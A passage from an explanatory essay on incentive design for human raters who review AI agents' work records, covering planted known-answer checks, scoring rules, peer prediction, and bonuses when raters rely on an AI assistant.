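Tying a bonus to planted faults makes it easier to judge who has earned it, but when only 5% of records contain one, it barely reduces the bonus needed per catch. A careful review raises the chance of catching a planted fault by 60 percentage points. If skimming saves the rater $150 a record, the bonus must be $5,000 per catch to offset that, compared with $6,250 for naturally occurring faults. Raising the rate of planted faults to 20% would reduce the bonus to $1,250, but a careful rater would catch four times as many, so the annual cost would stay at $84,000 per rater.

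The total bonus needed falls when the rater gains less by skimming. With time tracking, skimming is worth only $25 a record in the running example, or $12,000 a year. A careful rater has an 84.7% chance of reaching the mark of 15, and a skimmer has almost no chance, so a pass-or-fail bonus of about $14,200 makes careful work pay better than skimming. A linear bonus, which pays the same amount for every catch, must be at least $833 a catch. Either plan adds 10% to 12% to a careful rater's annual wage of $115,200. The company can afford this only because it uses both controls. Time tracking alone does not make anyone read, and checks without time tracking would require a bonus of almost three-quarters of the wage.

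Harsher payment rules work poorly for long records. In Shah and Zhou's *Double or Nothing* (2014), the payment multiplies with each correct answer to a known-answer question and drops to zero after a wrong one, though workers may skip questions when unsure. This can work when a careful person is nearly always right about the questions they choose to answer. But a careful rater who misses three faults in ten would catch all 24 checks in only about one year in 5,000. *Swift Linked Data Miner* refused to pay for a whole batch of work after one missed check, which would have a similar effect.

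Experiments on these bonuses have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Harris in which rewards tied to golden questions improved accuracy. In the face-labelling experiments, a bonus paid after the task did not improve quality by itself, but a design that combined checks, feedback, warnings and bonuses did.

### Why raters drift towards the pass mark

An ordinary statistical test assumes that the thing being tested stays the same. A factory can become more certain of the quality of a batch of bolts by measuring more of them, because bolts do not respond to the test. But once a test of raters is accurate enough that a careful rater almost always passes, the rater can respond by taking a little less care and still expect to pass.

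Suppose the company could afford 240 checks a year and kept the pass mark at the same proportion, 150. A careful rater would pass 99.5% of the time, and a bonus of about $12,100 would be enough to discourage outright skimming. But a rater who skimmed 16 of the year's 480 records would still pass 97% of the time. This would save time worth $400 and reduce the expected bonus by about $300, leaving the rater about $100 better off. With only 24 checks and a $14,200 bonus, the same 16 skims would reduce the expected bonus by about $800, because a careful rater clears the pass mark by a smaller margin.

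Liu and colleagues express the rater's choice in a formula. In their simplest case, each check gives a score equal to the rater's true quality *θ* plus random noise with a standard deviation of one. The rater receives a bonus *b* if the average of *n* scores reaches the pass mark *τ*. One more unit of quality then raises the expected bonus at the rate

*b* √(*n*/2π) · exp(−*n*(*θ* − *τ*)²/2)

This is a bell-shaped curve centred on the pass mark. Extra care is most valuable to a rater close to the mark and has almost no value to one far above it. The rater keeps improving until a little more quality is no longer worth the effort. As *n* grows, the bell becomes taller and narrower, and the rater stops closer to the pass mark, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to √(log *n*/*n*). The chance of failing by bad luck shrinks on the order of 1/√(*n* log *n*). If the rater's quality were fixed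 above the mark, that chance would fall much faster, at an exponential rate.

The company can respond by raising the mark until raters produce the quality it wants. But their work will still be only just above the mark, so some will miss the bonus through bad luck. Risk-averse raters want compensation for that risk, and paying it is the main source of the company's loss.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways of basing a rater's pay on check results. They measure how much less the company gains when it sees only *n* results than when it can observe the rater's care directly. This loss shrinks on the order of 1/√(*n* log *n*) with the best pass-or-fail bonus and 1/*n* with the best linear bonus, and they prove that no other contract has a faster rate than the linear one. Going from 24 checks to 96 would cut the loss to about 42% of its former size under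 a pass-or-fail bonus and to 25% under a linear one. These rates do not show which plan loses less at 24 checks, because they describe only how the loss shrinks as checks accumulate.

The linear bonus does better because each catch earns the same amount, however many the rater has already made. A rater who has passed the mark in September still has a reason to read carefully in October. But according to the golden-questions paper, a linear bonus gives the company less control over how carefully raters work. With a pass mark, the company can state a standard and expect raters to stay close to it. In the example, the linear plan also pays a skimmer about $2,000 a year for lucky catches, while the pass-or-fail plan pays nothing.

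Both results assume that raters dislike risk, know the contract and can choose any level of care, with each improvement taking more effort than the last. If raters did not mind risk and the company could charge them for failures, a single check would be enough. If raters could choose only between a few fixed levels of care, a pass-or-fail bonus would work much better. Frick and others proved that the loss then falls exponentially. A company that sees only careful reviews and skimmed ones is close to that case, but people who do long reviews can usually choose a level of care in between.

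### Asking a senior rater, or the same rater again

An employer without enough good checks can have a senior rater repeat some of the work. *How Humans Help LLMs* examines this for people choosing between two chatbot replies. Let *η* be the share of items that a rater treats carefully, and suppose that the rater flips a coin on the rest. The chance of agreeing with an expert is then

½ + *cη*/2

where *c* is larger when careful people find the choice clear and the expert sees it the same way. If *c* is 0.9, a rater who is careful 95% of the time agrees with the expert on 92.8% of items, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 86%. If *c* is 0.2, the two agree with the expert on 59.5% and 58%, which is almost impossible to distinguish in a small sample.

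Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four real preference datasets, an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 items to keep the combined error rate reasonable, even if the expert understood people's preferences perfectly. The fourth dataset contained clearer choices and needed far fewer. They point out that a company able to pay experts for so much checking could hire them to do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

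Even when the choices are clear, senior review of long records is a poor way to check raters, because faults are too rare. If a senior rater repeated 24 of a rater's reviews, chosen at random, those records would contain about one serious fault on average. For 38% of raters they would contain none, so the comparison would reveal almost nothing about missed faults. It would also take 72 hours per rater, as much reading as the 24 planted checks. Senior review is better suited to confirming reported faults, examining raters who did badly on the checks, and judging whether raters' written reasons show that they understood the log. The senior rater also doesn't need to pick records at random. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a method by Hung and others that selects the answers that would be most informative to confirm.

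Liu and colleagues propose giving raters some items twice and counting how often their two verdicts match. The chance of a match is ½ + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2, where *η* is the share of the time a rater is careful and *δ* allows for careful raters changing their minds. With *δ* at 0.02, a rater who is careful 95% of the time matches their earlier verdict on 96.6% of items, and one who is careful 80% of the time does so on 89.2%. The method needs no expert and does not penalise raters for unusual preferences. In most of their calculations it worked better than expert review, especially when the choices were close.

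Repeating items to check a rater's consistency would work poorly for long records. The method assumes that careless raters guess, but a skimmer who approves every record is perfectly consistent. A rater can also make the same mistake twice, and will probably remember a log that took three hours to read. Repeating items makes most sense for short comparisons with no agreed answer, or for small parts of a record, such as a score for the clarity of its final report.

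### Appeals and what to tell raters

Some answer keys will be wrong. An expert may have misunderstood the task, or a rater may have found a serious fault that the person who built the check overlooked. If one of the 24 keys is wrong and no rater can satisfy it, a careful rater has only 23 chances to make 15 catches. The risk of failing rises from 15% to 23%, which costs the rater almost $1,100 of a $14,200 bonus on average. The error affects everyone who receives that check, and the best raters are the most likely to notice it.

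Raters need a way to challenge the result of a check before the company settles the bonus. Someone other than the person who built the check should decide the appeal. If the rater is right, the company should remove the item from everyone's score, not only that rater's, and adjust the pass mark. It could allow a few appeals without penalty, which would discourage raters from contesting every miss while protecting those with a good case. Successful appeals would also show which experts write unreliable answer keys.

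The company has to reveal a check for a rater to appeal it, and other raters may then learn of it too. The company can limit this problem by releasing results every three months and retiring the revealed items at the same time. Raters would still learn of their mistakes well before the annual bonus.

The employer should tell raters from the start that checks exist, roughly how common they are and how they affect pay. A bonus cannot encourage care if raters don't know about it, and raters who discover secret tests may reasonably conclude that their employer does not trust them. The Prolific participants knew about their checks, and the realistic checks still separated accurate raters from the rest.

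Telling people how they did can also improve their work. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried five changes to the face-labelling task: paying more for crowded photographs, paying a bonus afterwards, splitting up the work, having workers improve each other's answers, and adding visible gold (checks that show workers their accuracy as they go). Only visible gold improved quality. Their best version combined it with warnings and bonuses, and raised accuracy by 7.5% over the same task without visible gold. In an earlier study they describe, one question in five was a visible check, and the system warned workers with low accuracy and let them reread the instructions before blocking them.

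Whether to publish the exact pass mark is less clear. Publishing it helps raters work out how careless they can be and still pass. But keeping it secret makes the bonus feel like a matter of luck, and the company could raise the mark after seeing the results to save money. When the bonus is worth more than a month's pay, raters have good reason to insist on knowing the mark in advance.

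## Scoring judgements when nobody knows the answer

Known-answer checks need an answer key, and much of the work that raters judge has none when they submit their verdicts. Sometimes a later event shows whether a verdict was right, as when a program that a rater approved runs for three months and then fails. In those cases, the employer can pay raters for accurate forecasts. For other work, such as a strategy memo, no later event will show who was right, so the employer can only compare a rater's verdict with those of other raters.

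### Forecasts that later events settle

Suppose a rater has read the record of an agent that built a billing program, and the company will know in three months whether the program failed. The company asks for the probability of failure instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It can then pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a rater gets the highest expected pay by stating their true probability. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give three such rules. The quadratic one is

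score = 2 × (the probability stated for what happened) − (the sum of the squares of all stated probabilities)

A forecast of 30% failure and 70% success scores 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if the program fails and 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it works. Scores lie between −1 and 1. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number keeps the rule proper, so the company can pay $50 × (1 + score) and never ask for money back. The last column below shows what a rater who believes the chance of failure is 30% can expect from each report.

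| Stated chance of failure | Pay if it fails | Pay if it works | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $70 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $75 |
| 30% | $51 | $91 | $79 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $30 |

The rule rewards honest reports but gives the rater little reason to investigate. Suppose the invented company eventually learns of every serious fault in its records. A rater who never opens the log can honestly report the base rate of 4% and expect $96.16. One who skims for thirty minutes can expect $96.53, and one who reads carefully for three hours can expect $98.81, which is only $2.28 more. To cover the $150 cost of care, the company would have to multiply every payment by about 66, and a careful rater would then collect almost $6,500 a record.

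Another proper rule gets the same effort for far less money. Li and Libgober (2023) describe a V-shaped scoring rule in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*. The forecaster names an outcome and earns a reward only if it happens. The rarer outcome carries the larger reward, set so that someone who knows only the base rate expects to earn the same whichever outcome they name. At a base rate of 4%, the larger reward must be 24 times the smaller. If the company pays $6,250 for a correct report of a fault and $260 for a correct all-clear, a careful rater averages $425 a record, a skimmer $275, and someone who flags everything or nothing without reading $250.

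Without the all-clear payment, a rater who flagged every record would average $250 from the $6,250 bounty, while a careful one would average $175. Under the V-shaped rule, a rater does best to report a fault whenever they think one is more than 4% likely, so the company learns less than it would from a stated probability. The $425 is still more than twice the wage for the review, although time tracking would bring it down to about $71 by cutting the gain from skimming to $25. Raters would also have to wait for this money until the outcome was known.

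### One final report or several

Reviewing a long record can take days, and the rater's opinion changes along the way. Li and Libgober study whether an employer gains by collecting reports during the investigation. In their model, a forecaster decides in each period whether to make the effort to search. A search may turn up a red flag or a green flag. Only the forecaster sees the flag, and the forecaster could also invent one. Once a flag appears, further searching adds nothing. The employer sees the reports and the eventual outcome, and can offer a reward with a fixed maximum. The employer wants to keep the forecaster searching for as long as possible.

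A single report at the end can do as well as any more elaborate contract under any one of these conditions:

- a search that finds nothing leaves the forecaster's opinion unchanged;
- any flag reveals the outcome for certain;
- only one kind of flag can appear.

Our example meets the last two conditions. The rater either finds a serious fault, which is conclusive, or finds nothing and grows more confident that the work is sound, so one final verdict is enough. A financial model built over a simulated week may be different, since the log could contain odd assumptions that might be harmless and reassuring tests that might have missed something. In one of Li and Libgober's numerical examples, with inconclusive flags of both kinds, reports over time could sustain ten periods of search when each period cost up to 4.9% of the maximum reward, compared with 4.1% for a single final report.

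Collecting reports over time can help because the reward that best motivates a rater to search depends on what the rater currently believes. After two days without a warning sign, a rater is fairly sure that the work is sound, and a large reward for saying so makes it tempting to stop searching. The employer can lower that reward as the days pass but should not raise it. If a reassuring finding paid more on Thursday than on Tuesday, the rater could do nothing until Thursday and then invent one. Li and Libgober prove that some contract in which the reward for reassuring findings never rises achieves the most effort possible.

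They prove these results but do not test them on people, and interim reports take time to write and read. For most fault-finding, an employer should ask for one verdict at the end. Interim reports are worth trying on investigations where evidence can point either way without settling the matter.

### Predicting another rater's report

If no outcome will ever show whether a judgement was right, the company can have two people judge the same record and pay each based on how their verdicts compare. This is called peer scoring or peer prediction. The simplest version pays both raters when they agree, which discourages them from reporting anything unusual. A rater who finds a subtle fault that only three in ten careful colleagues would notice earns more on average by not reporting it.

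Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with product reviews. In their example, half of all products are good and half are poor. Good products make a good impression on 85% of reviewers, and poor products make a good impression on 45%. A reviewer with a bad impression should still think there is a 54% chance that the next reviewer had a good one. If reviewers are paid only for agreeing with the next reviewer, this one should lie and report a good impression.

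The solution is to score a prediction instead of whether two reports match. From each report, the employer calculates the probability that another reviewer will report a good impression, which is 54% after a bad report and 71% after a good one. The employer then uses a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the other reviewer's actual report. Under the quadratic rule, a reviewer with a bad impression expects a score of 0.50 for reporting it and 0.44 for claiming a good one. Reviewers don't need to do the arithmetic, as long as they trust the employer to do it properly.

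The method assumes that everyone agrees on the base rate and the error rates, that raters do not mind risk, and that their impressions are independent given the true quality. It also assumes that the other rater is honest. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to abandon it. But there are other equilibria. If every reviewer in the example reports a good impression regardless of the product, each scores 0.83, compared with an average of 0.56 when everyone is honest. Reviewers can do this without trying the product, and anyone who reports a bad impression instead loses money.

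### Requiring a whole batch to match

Bohren and Kravitz (2013), *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, assume limited liability, so workers can't be fined, and reach a different contract. In their example, a website hires people to screen uploaded images, 5% of which are obscene. Looking at an image takes 2 cents' worth of the worker's time and always shows whether it is obscene. If the site could fine workers, it could pay 2 cents an image, give one image in ten to a second worker and charge $3.98 for a mismatch.

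Without fines, it is expensive to get workers to look at each image. A worker who approves everything unseen matches a careful colleague 95% of the time, so looking raises the chance of payment by only 5 percentage points. The wage must therefore be 40 cents an image, or 80 cents for the two workers. Bohren and Kravitz reduce the cost by grouping ten images and paying only if all the compared answers match. Someone who approves all ten unseen has a 40% chance of losing the pay for the whole group. The site's cost falls to just under 10 cents an image for both workers.

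This depends on careful workers never making mistakes. If the invented company compared two careful raters on all 40 of a month's records, they would agree on every record in only 51% of months, because each misses three faults in ten. A skimmer and a careful rater would match on all 40 in 34% of months. The bonus needed to make care worthwhile would exceed $36,000 a month. Worse, two skimmers would match in 75% of months, and two raters who approved everything would match every month.

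### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the reward for approving everything. They give a rater one point for agreeing with a colleague on a shared item, then subtract the agreement that the two would reach by chance. To estimate that chance, the employer looks at other items, which the two did not share. If one rater flags a share *x* of those items and the other a share *y*, the score is

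agreement (1 or 0) − [*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)]

Two raters who approve everything always agree, but because *x* and *y* are both zero, the employer subtracts one point and they score zero. Raters who flag records at random also average zero. The average score is twice the difference between how often both raters flag the same record and how often they would if their flags were unrelated.

Suppose 4% of records contain a problem, and two careful raters working independently each catch 70% of the problems and raise no false alarms. Both will flag 1.96% of records (4% × 0.7 × 0.7). If their flags were unrelated, both would flag the same record only 0.08% of the time (2.8% × 2.8%). The raters also agree on leaving records unflagged more often than chance, by the same margin, so their total agreement above chance is twice the difference, or about 0.038 per record.

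| Pair of raters | Both flag | Average score per record |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 1.96% | 0.038 |
| One careful, one skimming | 0.28% | 0.005 |
| Both skimming | 0.04% | 0.001 |

If the colleague is careful, a bonus of $4,650 a point makes a careful review worth $150 more than a skim. The careful rater then averages $175 a record, the same as under a $6,250 bounty, and the company never needs to learn which flags were right. But both members of a pair get the same score, so a careful rater paired with a skimmer earns as little as the skimmer does. When the colleague skims, a careful review adds only about $21 to the expected bonus, so if everybody skims, no rater gains by being the first to review carefully.

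Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest, full effort is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their proof assumes yes-or-no verdicts, items that look alike beforehand, and raters who are right more often than not when they try and no better than chance when they don't. Raters must also not know who their colleague is. Equilibria in which nobody works are still possible but pay nothing. Another equilibrium, in which everyone works and then reports the opposite of what they found, pays as much as honesty, but raters would be unlikely to settle on it.

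They also show that a few trusted raters can eliminate the lazy equilibria, however rarely other raters are compared with them. But the rarer these comparisons are, the larger the bonus must be. Suppose one comparison in ten is with a senior rater who is always careful, and everyone else skims. A rater would then need a bonus of about $20,300 a point to cover the cost of being careful. At that rate, the company would pay an average of $766 a record once every rater was careful.

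Shared records also give much weaker evidence than planted faults, because few of them contain a serious fault. Repeat reviews by a senior rater have the same problem. Even if two careful raters both reviewed all 40 of a month's records, in 45% of months there would be no serious fault that both caught.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, later extended the method to more than two possible verdicts and proved that no equilibrium pays more than honesty. Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studies raters whose evidence is more detailed than the form lets them report. This is normal in reviewing long records, where a rater may be 20%, 60% or 90% sure of a fault but must tick yes or no, and so needs a threshold for saying yes. Monroe finds that, for several well-known scoring methods, most of the equilibria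 proved for yes-or-no evidence disappear. She proposes a method with more stable thresholds, which gives the employer more choice over where raters set them.

### How shared advice produces false agreement

All these methods treat agreement between two raters as a sign that both examined the same record and judged it correctly. But raters can also agree by copying an AI assistant. In the example, the assistant flags 90% of serious faults, and two raters who copy its flags without reading the records score about 0.069 per record, nearly twice as much as the careful pair.

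When paired with a careful, independent rater, a rater scores higher by copying (0.048) than by also working carefully and independently (0.038). Careful independent work is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Raters who start from the flags and then read the log for anything the assistant missed score 0.073 as a pair, but each gains less than 0.004 of a point over copying for about three extra hours of work.

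The company may benefit from copied flags here, since this assistant finds more than a careful person does alone, but copiers would also score highly if the flags were bad. If the assistant also wrongly flagged 5% of sound records, two copiers would repeat every false alarm, and their score would rise to 0.154. The formula measures how far two raters' flags vary together, so shared mistakes count as much as shared discoveries. A reputation built on agreement with colleagues would have the same flaw.

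### The dispute over peer scoring and spot checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) made this objection in general form in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their example is students grading each other's essays. Students can easily see an essay's length and grammatical errors, and they will agree if they all grade on those. The paper proves that no scoring method that uses only the raters' reports, without prior knowledge of how their evidence is distributed, can guarantee that honest work is the best-paid equilibrium. When reading takes effort, there are always settings in which every rater would be better off coordinating on the easy clue.

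An employer can respond by having a trusted expert evaluate a random sample. Gao and colleagues compare two ways to use those evaluations. In the simple scheme, raters receive a reward for matching the expert on the sampled items and a fixed payment on the rest. The combined scheme replaces the fixed payment with a peer score. They prove that, for all the general-purpose peer-scoring methods they knew of, the combined scheme needs at least as many expert evaluations as the simple one, even though it uses more information.

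Peer scoring motivates raters as a group, so it also discourages any one rater from abandoning the group's bad habits. Suppose a careful review costs a rater $150 and earns $3,000 more than a copied answer whenever an expert evaluates the record. If unsampled records pay a fixed amount, the company must sample 5% of records to make careful review worthwhile. Now add Dasgupta and Ghosh's score at $4,650 a point, and suppose everyone copies the assistant. If one rater starts working independently, their score drops from 0.069 to 0.048, which costs them $98 on each unsampled record. The company must now sample 8% of records to make independent work worthwhile.

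Dasgupta and Ghosh had argued the opposite in a footnote, where they claimed that random checks waste too much effort at the scale needed. Experiments do not settle the matter. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully under peer scoring and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. They also point to a grading system based on spot checks that a large university class used successfully for three years.

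The main reply is *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which says its results "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer scoring makes things worse. Xu and colleagues rate each scheme by the share of items an employer would have to spot-check to get the same effort for the same money. They cite earlier simulations in which peer scoring was about as good as spot-checking 20% of items when people were already working fairly hard.

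Gao and colleagues minimise the number of expert evaluations and ignore the cost of rewards, which makes sense when the reward is a grade, whereas Xu and colleagues minimise total pay. In Xu and colleagues' simplest case, two raters compete for a prize that has to be larger when the scores are noisier, so peer scores help if they reduce the noise. But Xu and colleagues assume that raters truthfully report what they saw, and they analyse a small change in one person's effort while everyone else keeps working. They do not show how to get raters to abandon a shortcut they already share. An employer whose raters all have the same assistant should give Gao and colleagues' result more weight.

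Another reply is to separate clues that take little effort to find from those that take careful work. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) assumes that people who do the work can predict what less careful people would say. A grader gives their own mark and may also give the mark they think someone would choose after checking only the grammar. For a long record, a rater could report both their own verdict and the one that the agent's closing summary would suggest. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes this approach as a partial solution.

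### Scoring what raters add to a model's answer

The employer can often get the low-effort answer itself by running the model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They cite a study which found that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers had used language models to cheat on a summarising task. Software that detects AI-written prose can't detect this kind of cheating when raters answer by ticking a box.

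The method first groups items by the label the employer's own model gives them. Within each group, it rewards two raters for agreeing on a shared item and deducts points when their answers to two different items match. If both raters copy the model, they give the same answer to every item in the group, so the reward and the deduction cancel and they score zero.

In the example, this removes the 0.069 that copiers earned. It also removes most of what careful raters earned, because agreement on faults the assistant flagged no longer counts. A careful pair now averages 0.004 a record, all of it from faults the assistant missed. Even if the pair shared all 480 of a year's records, they would both catch a fault the assistant missed only about once, on average. Careful rating once again pays better than copying, but these shared catches are so rare that one lucky or unlucky record could decide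 a year's bonus.

Either of two sets of assumptions restores the incentive for effort. The first deters every kind of cheating. It requires the employer's labels to account for nearly all the connection between one rater's model answers and another rater's answers, whether the other rater worked or copied. The second is weaker but deters simple cheating, in which a rater works on some items and copies or guesses on the rest. It requires that, among items that the employer's model labels the same, careful raters' answers correlate more strongly with each other than copied answers do with careful answers or with other copied answers.

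Zhang and colleagues tested both conditions on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models. The weaker condition held consistently when the employer and the cheating raters used the same model. The stronger condition usually failed because separate answers from language models remained correlated. When they added simulated cheaters to the data, their method was more robust on mixed groups than the alternatives they tested. They conclude that peer scoring can catch simple copying, but catching raters who do the work and then strategically mix in the model's answers may require many checks against known answers.

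These results apply to work where human judgement is the standard or people outperform the model, such as stating a preference between two replies or judging whether a comment is toxic. They don't apply to an assistant that finds 90% of faults when careful people find 70%. The employer also has to know which model raters use. If it supplies the assistant, it has the exact flags that raters saw. But two raters could secretly use another model, and if that model caught just half of the faults the employer's assistant missed, they could copy the other model's answers and score as much as the careful pair.

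## Paying raters who work with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can make a rater's verdicts more accurate while making the rater's own reading matter less. In the running example, 4% of records contain a serious fault, and the assistant flags 90% of those. A rater who copies the flags misses a serious fault in 0.4% of records, compared with 1.2% for a careful person working alone. The company still needs people to find the faults the assistant misses, but a rater has to read 250 records on average to come across one.

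The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. An employer may then rationally delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even when a person and the better AI together would produce the best work.

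### Why accuracy bonuses cost more as the assistant improves

Suppose the company pays a bonus for every correct verdict. A careful review catches 70% of the faults the assistant missed, and a skim catches 10%. Since 0.4% of records contain such a fault, a careful review raises the chance of a correct verdict by 0.24 percentage points. Skimming saves the rater $150 worth of time, so the bonus must be $62,500 ($150 divided by 0.0024) to make up for it.

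| Share of faults the assistant flags | Records with an unflagged fault | Bonus needed per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None (no assistant) | 4% | $6,250 |
| 50% | 2% | $12,500 |
| 90% | 0.4% | $62,500 |
| 99% | 0.04% | $625,000 |

Almost every verdict is correct whether or not anybody reads the log, so the company would pay this bonus almost every time. With the 90% assistant, bonuses for 19,200 records would cost about $1.2 billion a year. The company would also have to check every verdict, or check one in ten at random and pay $625,000 for each checked verdict that was correct.

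Choosing the worse assistant would be a mistake in this example, although these figures show why an employer might prefer it. A careful rater with the 50% assistant still lets a fault through in 0.6% of records, a higher rate than if the rater copied the 90% assistant without reading anything.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, the assistant errs with probability *p*. The rater chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs *c*(*e*), and corrects an AI error with probability *q*(*e*). Zero effort means submitting the assistant's answer. The chance that the final answer is correct is then

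*x* = 1 − *p* + *p* *q*(*e*)

Let *w*(*x*) be the expected payment at accuracy *x*. For a rater who does not mind risk, extra effort raises expected pay at the rate *p* *q*′(*e*) *w*′(*x*), where the primes mean rates of change. The rater keeps trying harder only while this exceeds the extra cost, *c*′(*e*). As *p* shrinks, *w*′(*x*) has to grow to sustain the same effort. If pay is linear, the slope is the same at every accuracy, and because pay can't fall below zero, the whole payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*.

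A non-linear rule could save money by being steep only near perfect accuracy. But Yin and colleagues show that, to sustain effort at every error rate, the slope at accuracy *x* must be at least *C*/(1 − *x*), where *C* is a constant that depends on the effort required. Integrating this slope gives a payment of at least *C* log(1/*p*), which still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Making the assistant ten times more reliable multiplies the minimum under linear pay by ten but adds only a fixed amount to the general minimum. If raters are averse to risk, the general minimum rises faster.

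The result applies to bonuses for overall accuracy, for random spot checks of ordinary work, and for agreement with colleagues as the paper models it. It assumes that each additional bit of effort brings smaller gains and is harder for the rater, that raters who make full effort always find the error, and that they never overturn a correct AI answer. It also assumes that raters know *p*, *q* and the pay rule.

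The proof also requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate, whereas a real employer can write a new contract for each assistant and judge many records together. Suppose the company checked all 40 of a month's verdicts and paid a bonus only if every one was right. A bonus of about $68,600 a month would be enough, an average of roughly $1,600 a record instead of $62,500. The bonus would still be seven times the monthly wage, and with the 99% assistant it would rise to about $631,000.

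A cheaper approach is to pay raters only when they correct the assistant. The theorem does not cover this scheme because the payment depends on whether the assistant was wrong as well as on whether the final verdict was right. A bounty of $62,500 for each confirmed fault that the assistant missed would cost $175 a record on average, since a careful rater finds one in 0.28% of records. But about a quarter of careful raters would find none all year, and the temptation to file false alarms would be roughly ten times as strong as under the $6,429 bounty for ordinary faults.

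### Planting faults that the assistant misses

Yin and colleagues propose what they call sentinel tasks. With probability *ρ*, the employer gives the rater an item on which it has forced the assistant to be wrong, and pays a bonus *b* if the rater corrects it. The rater doesn't know which items these are when deciding how hard to work. Effort then satisfies

*ρ* *μ*(*b*) *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

where *μ*(*b*) is how much the rater values the bonus. The assistant's error rate does not appear in the condition, so the same bonus works however good the assistant becomes.

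In the paper's simplest case, *q*(*e*) = *e* and the cost of effort is *e*²/2, which gives *e* = *ρ* *μ*(*b*). If the rater does not mind risk and the employer plants errors in 5% of items, a bonus of 16 produces an effort of 0.8. The expected bonus per item is *ρ* × *b* × *e* = 0.64. Half of that compensates the rater for the effort, and the other 0.32 is the rater's gain.

In the running example, planting faults in 5% of records requires a bonus of $5,000 for each one caught. This is the same bonus as for known-answer checks without an assistant, because the assistant does not help with planted faults. It would be the same even if the assistant flagged 99% of natural faults. A careful rater collects an average of $175 a record. A rater who copies the flags without opening the log saves $180 a record, slightly more than a skimmer, and discouraging this copying requires about $5,143 per catch.

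Harder records need larger bonuses or more frequent plants. If a careful review takes five hours instead of three and a skim still takes thirty minutes, the bonus at the same planting rate rises to $9,000. Time tracking lowers the bonus to the $833 calculated earlier and the average cost to about $29 a record.

Even these cheaper bonuses may not be worth paying. A careful review costs $180 in wages and $175 in bonuses per record, and in 0.28% of records it finds a real fault that the assistant missed. That comes to about $127,000 per fault, or about $75,000 with time tracking, before the cost of making the plants. If a missed fault would cost the company less than that, relying on the assistant alone is the better choice.

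The employer can make the plants in two main ways, by altering the assistant's output or by reusing old items on which the assistant made a real mistake that somebody later corrected. A company with long records could alter the output by withholding a correct flag, which avoids editing the log. But raters may become suspicious when an obvious fault has no flag, because the assistant normally catches that kind. Real mistakes look more natural but are scarce. In the example, the assistant misses about 77 faults a year across the whole company, and careful raters find only about 54 of them. Using both methods would give the company a larger supply of plants and make them harder to recognise.

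The plan also depends on what raters believe. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' effort changes when they misjudge an AI's ability, and therefore whether a better AI improves the joint result. Raters who think the assistant never fails will skim unless they know the company plants faults. The company should publish the planting rate and the bonus, and say that it sometimes withholds flags.

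Yin and colleagues tested their design in computer simulations. They used a post-election survey to estimate Americans' approval of messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and a protein dataset to estimate a relationship between two features of proteins. Their method chose which items to label as well as how to pay for them, and it reached a given statistical precision with about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. The simulated strategic workers followed the simple formulas above, so the savings do not come from observed human behaviour. In another simulation, workers made only 25% to 75% of the effort the employer expected. The method still did better than the alternatives, but people could depart from the model in other ways.

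### When raters can recognise the plants

Planted faults, like any known-answer check, stop encouraging care on other records if raters can always recognise them. If raters can recognise them only some of the time, the plan still works but costs more. The incentive depends on how likely a rater thinks it is that an ordinary-looking record contains a planted fault.

The table assumes that raters recognise some plants on sight but still have to read the log to find the fault. They catch 70% of the faults in recognised plants, the same share that a careful reader catches in any record.

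| Plants recognised on sight | Chance that any other record is planted | Bonus per catch | Average cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | $5,000 | $175 |
| 20% | 4.0% | $6,188 | $217 |
| 50% | 2.6% | $9,750 | $341 |
| 90% | 0.5% | $47,750 | $1,671 |
| All | 0% | No bonus works | – |

At 90% recognition, most of the money rewards raters for reading records they already know are plants. The company would do better to replace the plants than to raise the bonus. To check whether raters recognise the plants, it could compare how long they take to reach the fault in a planted record with how long they take to read as far in an ordinary record of the same length. If they read the plants much more slowly from the first page, they have probably recognised them.

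Yin and colleagues ran a simulation in which workers underestimated by 20% how likely an ordinary item was to be planted. Their method became somewhat less efficient but still beat the alternatives. They also point out that a planted error does not have to resemble a natural one perfectly. In proofreading, most of the work is reading closely enough to notice an error, and correcting it is easy. A planted error can therefore encourage careful reading as long as noticing it takes the same attention as noticing a natural one. The size of the error also matters, because a careful rater may reasonably accept a figure that is off by 1%, while one that is off by a factor of a hundred may be obvious at a glance.

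### An experiment that paid people to solve tasks themselves

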